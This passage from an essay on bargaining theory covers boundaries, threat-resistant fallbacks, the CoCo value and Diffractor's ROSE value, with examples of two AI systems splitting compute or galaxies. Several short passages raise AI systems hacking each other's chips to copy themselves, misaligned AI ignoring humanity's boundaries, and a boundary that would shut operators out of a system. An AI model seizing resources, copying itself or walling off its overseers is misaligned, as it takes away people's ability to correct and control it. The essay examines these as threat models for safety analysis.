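The number of bits that leak through a boundary is a poor measure of harm, though. Whether B will give in to a threat is a single bit, but if A learns it, A can decide whether to hold out for 80 or settle for 60. Temperature readings from B's office could carry millions of bits and be worth nothing to A. Counting bits can therefore detect a leak without measuring how much it changes the fallback.

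### Withdrawing instead of imagining the rival away

A fallback based on a rival's absence requires a guess about a world without that rival, whereas a protected fallback depends on what each party holds now and what it could do with those holdings behind its boundary. If the parties' holdings don't overlap, both can withdraw at the same time, so the protected fallback is always feasible.

On the lake with a single fishing ground, this avoids the infeasible baseline of (100, 100). The companies' boundaries enclose their boats and harbours but not the fishing ground. If walking away means staying in harbour, the fallback is (0, 0) and the companies split the catch evenly. If they may instead race for the fish, the fallback might again be (35, 5), and A gets 65. The boundary protects B's boats in both cases, but it doesn't determine what either company may do outside its harbour.

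The protected fallback also takes present holdings as given, so Hill's fence would protect the field that Hill stole.

Neighbours can also affect each other without entering each other's property. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the pseudonymous user tailcalled gives the example of a new building that blocks a neighbour's sunlight. Letting neighbours veto such buildings would prevent a great deal of useful housing. The commenter also expects that if an AI system enforced boundaries, people would claim boundary violations to get its help with whatever they wanted. Critch's measure doesn't settle such disputes, because both sunlight and its absence reach the neighbour through ordinary perception.

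### Bargaining again after a breach

In a comment on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov describes a hierarchy of bargains in which bargaining can continue after a boundary is breached. If the parties can't agree without violating a boundary, they move from trade towards conflict, but they can then bargain again from behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. If that also fails, they escalate further.

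On the lake, A's share would rise by 5 if it broke into B's waters, and by another 15 if it also got past the guards around B's nets. A therefore has a reason to stop only if it would lose more than it gained by crossing the next boundary. A tighter inner boundary limits B's losses, but it also makes breaking the outer one less risky for A, since the two can still make a deal afterwards.

Nesov thinks the last stage comes when one party pushes the world into a state where the other can no longer judge which outcomes are good. Nesov considers this a likely result if people build AI systems with the wrong goals, because such systems would ignore all of humanity's boundaries. Nesov doesn't count the destruction of one party as the last stage, because it only ends the game early.

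### Two AI systems in one data centre

Suppose two AI systems run in a data centre with 100 units of computing power. The operator guarantees 50 units to system A and 20 to system B, and releases the other 30 only if they agree on how to use them. If each system values computing power in proportion to the amount, Critch's proposal gives a definite fallback of (50, 20), and an even split of the surplus gives A 65 and B 35.

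The two systems' fallback depends on the operator, who controls the building, the electricity and the software that keeps them apart. If the operator would switch both systems off if talks failed, the fallback is (0, 0), and the systems should split the computing power evenly.

A boundary strong enough to keep the operator out would solve this problem but create a worse one, because nobody could correct the system after talks failed. Critch describes an AI system that accepts correction as opening its boundary so that people can shut it down or rewrite its code. The boundary therefore has to keep out the rival but let in the people responsible for oversight, and the fallback will depend partly on what those people do.

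The boundaries may also be easy to break. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that AI systems might seize each other's chips, by hacking them or sending a robot to tamper with them, and then run more copies of themselves. He thinks this could make cooperation less valuable, because a system could copy itself instead of looking for allies. He also suggests that future technology may favour attack over defence.

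Byrnes wonders how one system could prove to another that the code it shows is the code it runs. Carl Shulman replies that the two could openly build a third system designed to carry out their deal, then take turns handing over their physical resources to it in small amounts. In the data centre, if A and B each transferred one unit at a time, a party that stopped would be at most one unit ahead. Each would keep most of its protected fallback until late in the transfer. They would still have to agree on the deal's terms before building the third system.

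### Copies

Copying causes less trouble here than it does when each system claims what it could achieve without its rivals. A copy needs a computer to run on, so if A makes three copies of itself inside its own quota, they share the same 50 units. The problem returns if the operator guarantees every system a minimum, such as 10 units, because A could then start three more copies and claim another 30. The commenter tailcalled warns more generally that someone could mass-produce the simplest entity whose boundaries others have to respect.

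Critch's treatment of identical twins offers a partial solution. Suppose twins face the same choice and reason so similarly that they always act alike. Critch holds that no Markov blanket then separates one twin from an environment that contains the other, and that the two should count as one organism for this decision. By that test, A's identical copies would be one party with one guarantee. But copies with different tasks and memories may soon stop acting alike, and they would then count as separate parties even if they still pursued the same goal and would pool whatever they won.

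Measuring what crosses A's boundary also requires knowing which processes belong to A. Unlike a house, an AI system can move, running on one group of computers in the morning and another at night. A fixed list of machines would become outdated, and updating it would require some other way to identify the system.

### Galaxies outside every boundary

The proposal gives no clear answer for resources that nobody holds yet, because more than one fallback can respect every existing boundary. For example, no wall or settled convention assigns the galaxies to either AI system. If both systems walk away from the talks and stay at home, neither gets any galaxies, so the fallback is (0, 0). With that fallback, they divide the reachable galaxies evenly. But if they may launch probes after the talks fail, a one-year head start could give A everything and leave nothing to bargain over.

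An imagined agreement to respect boundaries doesn't help here, because the systems would first have to agree on what puts an empty galaxy within someone's boundaries. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* defines stealing in a way that would cover taking a galaxy only if the galaxy belonged within someone's resource boundaries. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty when he asks when something becomes someone's, and whether wild animals have rights to their territory.

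Carlsmith also imagines a group of people who love paperclips and gradually become richer and more powerful than everyone else without breaking any laws. They leave other people safe in backyards that are very large by today's standards, but use most of the future's resources to make paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, even though nobody's boundaries would have been crossed.

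Boundaries help with one dispute about distant galaxies. If A objects to suffering in B's half of the universe, then under a baseline of non-interference A has to offer B something in return for preventing it. Carlsmith argues that owning a backyard doesn't entitle anyone to abuse children there, and that the same should apply to digital minds. If the minds B creates have boundaries of their own, B violates those boundaries by making them suffer, and the baseline shouldn't include B's freedom to do so. A could then demand restraint without offering anything in return, though A would still need some way to enforce the demand inside B's territory.

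## Bargaining rules that resist threats without a no-interaction baseline

Boundaries and no-interaction baselines keep threats out of a bargain by separating the parties, either actually or hypothetically. In 2022, Diffractor tried to make threats unprofitable while leaving the parties free to affect each other. The two resulting proposals were meant to replace the CoCo value, which measures the gains from a deal against the point where each side uses its best threat.

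Suppose Bob has three options and Alice can do nothing except pay him.

| Bob's choice | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit himself | 10 | 41 | 51 |
| Follow the best joint plan | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Hurt Alice | −100 | 35 | −65 |

Bob should follow the joint plan and Alice should pay him for it, so they only have to settle the amount. Under the CoCo value, Bob threatens to hurt Alice, because carrying out the threat would put him 135 ahead of her. She pays him 82.5, which leaves her with −22.5 and him with 112.5. If Bob could bring her down to −200, she would pay him another 50.

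### An equilibrium as the fallback

Bob gets 41 by doing what is best for himself and only 35 by hurting Alice, so he would never hurt her for his own sake. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* therefore proposes a fallback in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the other does. If talks fail, neither party has reason to regret its choice. Here the fallback is (10, 41), and an even split of the surplus gives Alice 29.5 and Bob 60.5. The CoCo value would give the same shares if Bob had no way to hurt Alice.

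When both parties have choices, Diffractor uses a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes it with a mediator who draws a combination of moves from a lottery that everyone knows, then tells each player only its own move. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

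In a game of Chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if both dare. If only one dares, he gets 7 and the other gets 2. A mediator picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both swerve, only the first dares, or only the second dares. The mediator then tells each driver only his own move. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so he obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or dare. He obeys because swerving gives him 4 on average and daring gives him 3.5. Each driver averages 5 overall.

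A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' moves are independent. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria because parties who can carry out any joint plan can presumably also share a coin toss. Computers can also find a correlated equilibrium quickly, while finding a Nash equilibrium can be very hard.

Adopting this fallback means giving up one of the five conditions that, as Kalai and Kalai show, only the CoCo value meets together. They require that (1) the players' total is as large as possible, (2) a player who is ahead in every outcome ends up ahead, (3) adding a fixed sum to a player's payoffs adds the same sum to that player's share, (4) a new move that only mixes existing ones changes nothing, and (5) a new move never lowers its owner's share. Kalai and Kalai defend the last condition by saying that an arbitrator would naturally reward players for revealing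 more options, or at least not punish them.

Diffractor rejects that condition because of cases like Chicken. If the first driver's car has no steering wheel, the second driver does best to swerve, so the first gets 7 and the second gets 2. Once the first driver has a wheel, he can swerve too, and an even-handed rule gives them 6 each, so the extra option lowers his payoff by 1. The CoCo value avoids this drop only by letting the second driver threaten to crash into a car that cannot turn. With that threat, they get 4.5 each when the first driver has no wheel, so adding a wheel raises his payoff.

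Bob's case is similar. If he could only hurt Alice or follow the joint plan, hurting her would be his honest fallback, and he would get 112.5. Because he can also suit himself, his share falls to 60.5. Alice might concede a lot to someone who had no better alternative to hurting her, but that gives her no reason to concede as much to someone who has a better alternative.

The main difficulty is that a game can have many correlated equilibria. In Chicken, one of them is the outcome in which only the first driver dares, which leads to shares of 8.5 and 3.5 with side payments. The opposite outcome reverses the shares. As Forges and Ray explain, the correlated equilibria form a convex set, so any mixture of two is also an equilibrium. Every division between those extremes is therefore available, and the drivers must first bargain over which equilibrium to use as the fallback. One commenter suggested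 repeating this process until the remaining differences were too small to matter.

With more than two players, the fallback also depends on whether the players outside a group would join forces against it or act separately, as in Treutlein's example of three agents.

Another commenter pointed out that parties could gain by changing what they want before the talks. Suppose Bob comes to enjoy hurting Alice. As long as hurting her is worth less than 41 to him, nothing changes. At 41.1, it becomes his best option, the fallback jumps to (−100, 41.1), and his share rises from 60.5 to about 115.6. The same commenter doubted that the threats behind the CoCo value are as unreasonable as Diffractor thinks. A party that can choose its whole policy in advance may do well to choose to dare if talks fail.

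### Threat resistance

In September 2022 Diffractor proposed a different rule, the ROSE value, and stated precisely what it means to resist threats. Give each player a set of buttons that destroy other players' utility. The buttons cost nothing to press, and a player can combine them with any other move. If player i destroys an amount dᵢⱼ of player j's utility, up to some limit, then j's payoff becomes

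Uⱼ − (the sum of dᵢⱼ over all players i)

where Uⱼ is j's payoff in the original game. A rule is threat-resistant if adding these buttons leaves everyone's share unchanged, however powerful they are and however unequally the players hold them.

The CoCo value fails this test badly, since it rewards the owner of such a button for the harm the button could do. A correlated equilibrium doesn't pass reliably either. Bob would be indifferent to pressing a button that didn't affect his own payoff, so he would press it in one equilibrium but not in another.

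When Bob has all the moves and Alice can only pay, the ROSE value is simple:

Bob's share = the most he could get by suiting himself

Alice's share = the largest possible total − Bob's share

Bob gets 41 and Alice gets 90 − 41 = 49. Alice pays him 11 to follow the joint plan, plus perhaps a cent to make him prefer it. His ability to hurt her doesn't matter. If he enjoyed hurting her so much that it was worth 41.1 to him, his share would rise by only 0.1.

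Diffractor proved that no other rule meets all five of these conditions in this simple case: each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself, redundant moves change nothing, the parties achieve the largest total, gaining a move never makes Bob worse off, and the rule is threat-resistant.

The proof begins with a smaller game in which Bob can either follow the joint plan, which gives Alice 60 and Bob 30, or press a button that gives Alice 49 and Bob 41. Alice can guarantee herself 49 by refusing to pay anything, and Bob can guarantee himself 41 by pressing the button. These guarantees add up to the full 90 available, so they must be the shares.

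Now give Bob buttons that destroy his own utility or Alice's. By threat resistance, the shares stay at 49 and 41.

The shares still don't change when Bob gets back the two moves that the smaller game left out, because both are redundant. Suiting himself has the same result as pressing the special button and destroying 39 units of Alice's utility. Hurting her has the same result as pressing the button and destroying 149 units of her utility and 6 of his own.

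The last step removes the special button and the destructive ones, which leaves the original game. Bob has lost moves, so he can't get more than 41. But he can still do what is best for himself, so he can't get less, and Alice gets the other 49.

The fourth condition is a limited version of the one Diffractor gave up. It holds for Bob in this game because Alice's only move is to pay.

### When both sides can act

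If both players have moves, the ROSE value averages the results of letting each go first. The first player commits to a move and can then pay the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff, rather than the response that is best for the other alone. For each move, the first player keeps that total minus the most the other could get without the payment. E1 is the largest amount player 1 can keep in this way, and E2 is the largest amount player 2 can keep.

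The player who goes second lets the first have that amount, proposes the best joint plan and keeps the rest. If S is the largest possible total, averaging the two orders gives

x1 = (S + E1 − E2)/2

x2 = (S − E1 + E2)/2

These are the same formulas as for an ordinary fallback, with E1 and E2 in place of d1 and d2. A destructive button doesn't help the first player, because it lowers the total and the other player's best payoff by the same amount. Players may also randomize. The second player then knows the odds of each move but not the result, because otherwise it could win every game of matching pennies.

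The two hot-dog sellers show how much this changes an ordinary bargain. If the first seller goes first, he takes the beach. The second seller would earn $100 at the beach and $80 at the airport, so the first pays him the $20 difference to go to the airport and keeps $580.

If the second seller goes first, he takes the beach instead. The first seller could then earn $300 by joining him or $240 at the airport. The second seller would earn $200 with the beach to himself, so he could pay the first seller $60 to stay away and keep $140. The first seller offers him that $140 to swap places, which leaves the first seller $540 of their best total of $680.

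The averages are $560 and $120, compared with $440 and $240 under the CoCo value. The CoCo value involves no spiteful threat in this game, so removing spite can't explain the difference. The ROSE value gives the first seller $260 more than he would earn from rivalry, and the second only $20 more.

Diffractor also connects the ROSE value to a rule for responding to unfair offers, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose Alice offers Bob $40 out of $100 and he thinks $50 is fair. Bob accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. Alice would keep $60 if he accepted, so she expects slightly less than $50 and gains nothing by being greedy. They still usually reach a deal.

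Each hot-dog seller could likewise regard the result of going first as fair and refuse to let the other have more than it allows. The first seller would then get at most $540 and the second at most $100. Splitting the remaining $40 evenly gives the first seller $560 and the second $120, which is the ROSE value. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* doubted that Yudkowsky's rule is enough to prevent threats, even combined with choosing one's policy in advance.

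### More than two players

Diffractor first tried to extend the rule to larger groups by dividing the players into two teams. Players join a team one at a time in random order, and each gets the value it adds to the team. A player's average payoff over all orders is its Shapley value.

This method failed in an example about a shared house with a bomb in it. The bomb counts as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Everyone else also gets 0 if it explodes, and would do much better if it didn't. The bomb can guarantee itself 0, so it needs a payment of 1 not to explode. Almost any team that includes the bomb has to make that payment, so adding the bomb nearly always lowers the team's earnings. The bomb's average share is therefore only slightly above −1, which is less than the 0 it gets by exploding, so it explodes.

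The final version puts all the players in a single random order. The last player would act only in its own interest, so the player before it pays it just enough to help. Earlier players anticipate this and make payments of their own. Each player receives the amount it adds to what the players ahead of it can extract together. A player's ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction") is the average of this amount over all orders. Every player now gets at least what it can guarantee itself.

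Ten players can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Diffractor suggests calculating a random sample of these orders, but doesn't know of an efficient way to calculate even one in a large game.

### Four answers for Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice would have 20 if Bob were absent, and Bob would have 35 if Alice were absent. The no-interaction baseline then gives a surplus of 35, with Alice receiving 37.5 and Bob 52.5.

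| Rule | Starting point | Alice pays | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | (−100, 35) | 82.5 | −22.5 | 112.5 |
| Equilibrium fallback | (10, 41) | 30.5 | 29.5 | 60.5 |
| No-interaction baseline | (20, 35) | 22.5 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| ROSE value | Bob's best payoff of 41 | 11 | 49 | 41 |

The CoCo value rewards Bob for the harm he could do. The equilibrium fallback rewards him only for harm that he would do for his own benefit, which leaves Alice with 10 instead of 20. The no-interaction baseline doesn't reward him for either kind of harm. All three then split the surplus evenly.

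The ROSE value starts Bob at a higher payoff than the no-interaction baseline does, but it gives Alice all of the surplus. She only has to match what Bob could get by doing what is best for himself. He would do better under the no-interaction baseline, even though it starts him at only 35.

Threat resistance allows Bob to profit from harming Alice, which Gauthier's proviso forbids. When he does what is best for himself, he already gets 6 more than he would without her, and she gets 10 less than she would without him. If he could get 75 by robbing her, the ROSE value would give him 75 and leave her with 15. The no-interaction shares would stay at 37.5 for him and 52.5 for her.

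The master in Gauthier's example is in the same position as a robber. If the slave can only offer payment, the ROSE value lets the master keep the 60 he gets by coercion and gives the slave the other 40 of their joint 100. The freed slave has a reason to keep this bargain because he would make only 30 by leaving. But the master still gets 10 more than under the absence fallback, because he gains so much from slavery.

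### Several ROSE points

For two players who can pay each other, the ROSE value is a single pair of numbers. Diffractor has adapted the uniqueness proof to games in which both players can act, but the adapted proof needs conditions that are less natural, and Diffractor isn't fully satisfied with it.

If the players can't make payments, the rule may have several solutions, called ROSE points. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose among deals worth (10, 0), (8, 8) and (0, 10), or a lottery over them, and get nothing if they disagree. They have no common currency, so the rule takes an exchange rate from the trade-offs available at each deal. A deal is a ROSE point if, at that rate, both players give up the same amount relative to the best they could hope for.

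Alice and Bob each give up 2 at (8, 8). At (5, 8.75), Alice gives up 5 and Bob 1.25, but these sacrifices count as equal because Alice must lose 4 units for Bob to gain 1 on that part of the frontier. By symmetry, (8.75, 5) is also a ROSE point. Nash's rule picks only (8, 8), which seems the obvious choice.

The ROSE points have an advantage when disagreement becomes worse for one side. Suppose failed talks would now leave Alice with −100 and Bob still with 0. Nash's rule then gives Bob his favourite deal, (0, 10), because Alice has so much to lose, but the three ROSE points stay the same. A bad fallback affects them only if it changes the most that one side can demand before the other walks away.

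Every ROSE point is also at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite deal. Here the coin toss is worth 5 to each. Diffractor recommends comparing a proposed deal with the coin toss as a practical test, and Nash's (0, 10) fails because one party gets 0.

Diffractor suggests choosing among ROSE points through another round of bargaining. Suppose Alice and Bob get 5 each if they fail to choose, which is the worst that either would get at any of the three points. If they apply the rule again to the deals between those points, the worst result for either rises to about 6.9, and after a third round to about 7.6. Repeating the process brings them steadily closer to (8, 8). Diffractor is unsure what the fallback in these extra rounds should be. A commenter objected that one obstinate player could still threaten to ruin everything over the last small difference.

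### Conditional threats

The buttons in the definition of threat resistance do the same damage whatever the target does, so a threat that depends on the target's choice can still work against a rule that meets the definition.

Suppose Alice can set a trap that reduces Bob's payoff by 41 if he suits himself or hurts her, but does nothing if he follows the joint plan. If she goes first and sets it, Bob's best payoff is the 30 he gets from the joint plan. Alice no longer has to pay him, so she gets 60. If Bob goes first, he still gets 41 and she gets 49. The averages are 54.5 for Alice and 35.5 for Bob, so the trap moves 5.5 from him to her.

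A button that lowered Bob's payoff by 41 whatever he did would gain Alice nothing. The total would fall from 90 to 49 and Bob's best payoff from 41 to 0, so she could still extract only 49.

Making the trap more harmful wouldn't help Alice either. Even if it reduced Bob's payoff by 1,000, she could extract no more than 60, the most she gets from any outcome without a payment. The CoCo value doesn't limit what she could gain from a more harmful threat in this way. Diffractor expects that if both sides became expert at conditional threats, the result would approach an even mixture of the two sides' preferred outcomes.

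It is hard to exclude these threats without also excluding reasonable precautions. A homeowner who guards his gold makes life worse for others only if they try to steal it. His guard works the same way as Alice's trap, and a rule that ignored both would favour the thief. Promised rewards cause a similar problem, because a party can describe the same payments as a bonus for one choice or a penalty for the others.

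### The baker's cent

A reader of the proposal gave an example in which the ROSE value seems unfair to someone who has threatened nobody. Bob has baked a loaf that he can give to Alice or throw away. He has no use for it, so under the rule Alice pays him one cent.

Bob could telephone her before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she would have to promise him $1.01, because otherwise he would do better not to bake. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she buys it, which still gives Bob an expected profit of one cent.

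Suppose the loaf is worth $5 to Alice. With the no-interaction baseline, she and Bob would agree on $2.50 if he had already baked it, giving him a profit of $1.50. If they settled the price beforehand, they would agree on $3, and his profit would be $2.

The ROSE value does split the gains from some sales. Diffractor notes that if a widget is worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer, the price should be $9. That sale happens only if both accept the same price, so the seller can go first and insist on $13. The baker, by contrast, can only hand over the loaf or bin it. If he could commit to binning it unless Alice paid $5, the rule would give them $2.50 each. Such a commitment is ordinary commerce, but it is also a conditional threat to destroy something Alice wants.

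### Later work

After an earlier candidate failed, Diffractor later reported finding a rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but added that much work remained. By December 2024, Diffractor's newer posts were about other parts of decision theory.

By contrast, Kohlberg and Neyman count the ability to make threats as part of the worth of a player's position in the 2021 version of their paper. They derive their value for any number of players from axioms, and note that it coincides with the CoCo value for two players with private information. Diffractor leaves open whether the ROSE value can be extended to private information.

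As part of its work on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models endorse irreversible commitments before they have considered safer options.

### What each rule needs to know

The ROSE value uses only what the parties can do while both are present, so no one has to imagine a world without one of them. The hot-dog sellers could not both receive their no-interaction baselines. One would earn $600 and the other $200 if each had the beach to himself, which together is $120 more than the most they can earn in total when both are in town. Two AI systems could apply the ROSE value without deciding whether "absent" means never built, switched off or passive.

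They would need much more information about their actual situation, though, because the rule requires the payoffs from every combination of moves that could affect E1 or E2. Even the fishing companies' three fallbacks are not enough to apply it, because they leave out what B would earn if it raced for fish while A kept to its own shore. A no-interaction baseline needs only the two stand-alone payoffs and the best joint total. It doesn't depend on how one party might attack the other, even by methods nobody has thought of yet.

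The ROSE value can also be more sensitive to lies than the no-interaction baseline. If Bob convinces Alice that suiting himself is worth 55 to him instead of 41, she has to pay him 14 more. Under the no-interaction baseline, exaggerating his stand-alone payoff by 14 would gain him only 7. Alice might be able to check the first claim by watching what Bob does when they have no deal, but she can't check the second that way, because she can't observe how he would live in a world without her.

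The two approaches differ most when one party can take what both want. Suppose AI system A has a head start of a year and will reach every galaxy before system B, whatever B does. Taking them all is A's best option even if it bears B no ill will, so the equilibrium fallback gives A everything. The ROSE value does too, because A owes B nothing if A goes first, and B cannot stop A if B goes first. With a no-interaction baseline and equal losses, A's head start would be worth only three galaxies.
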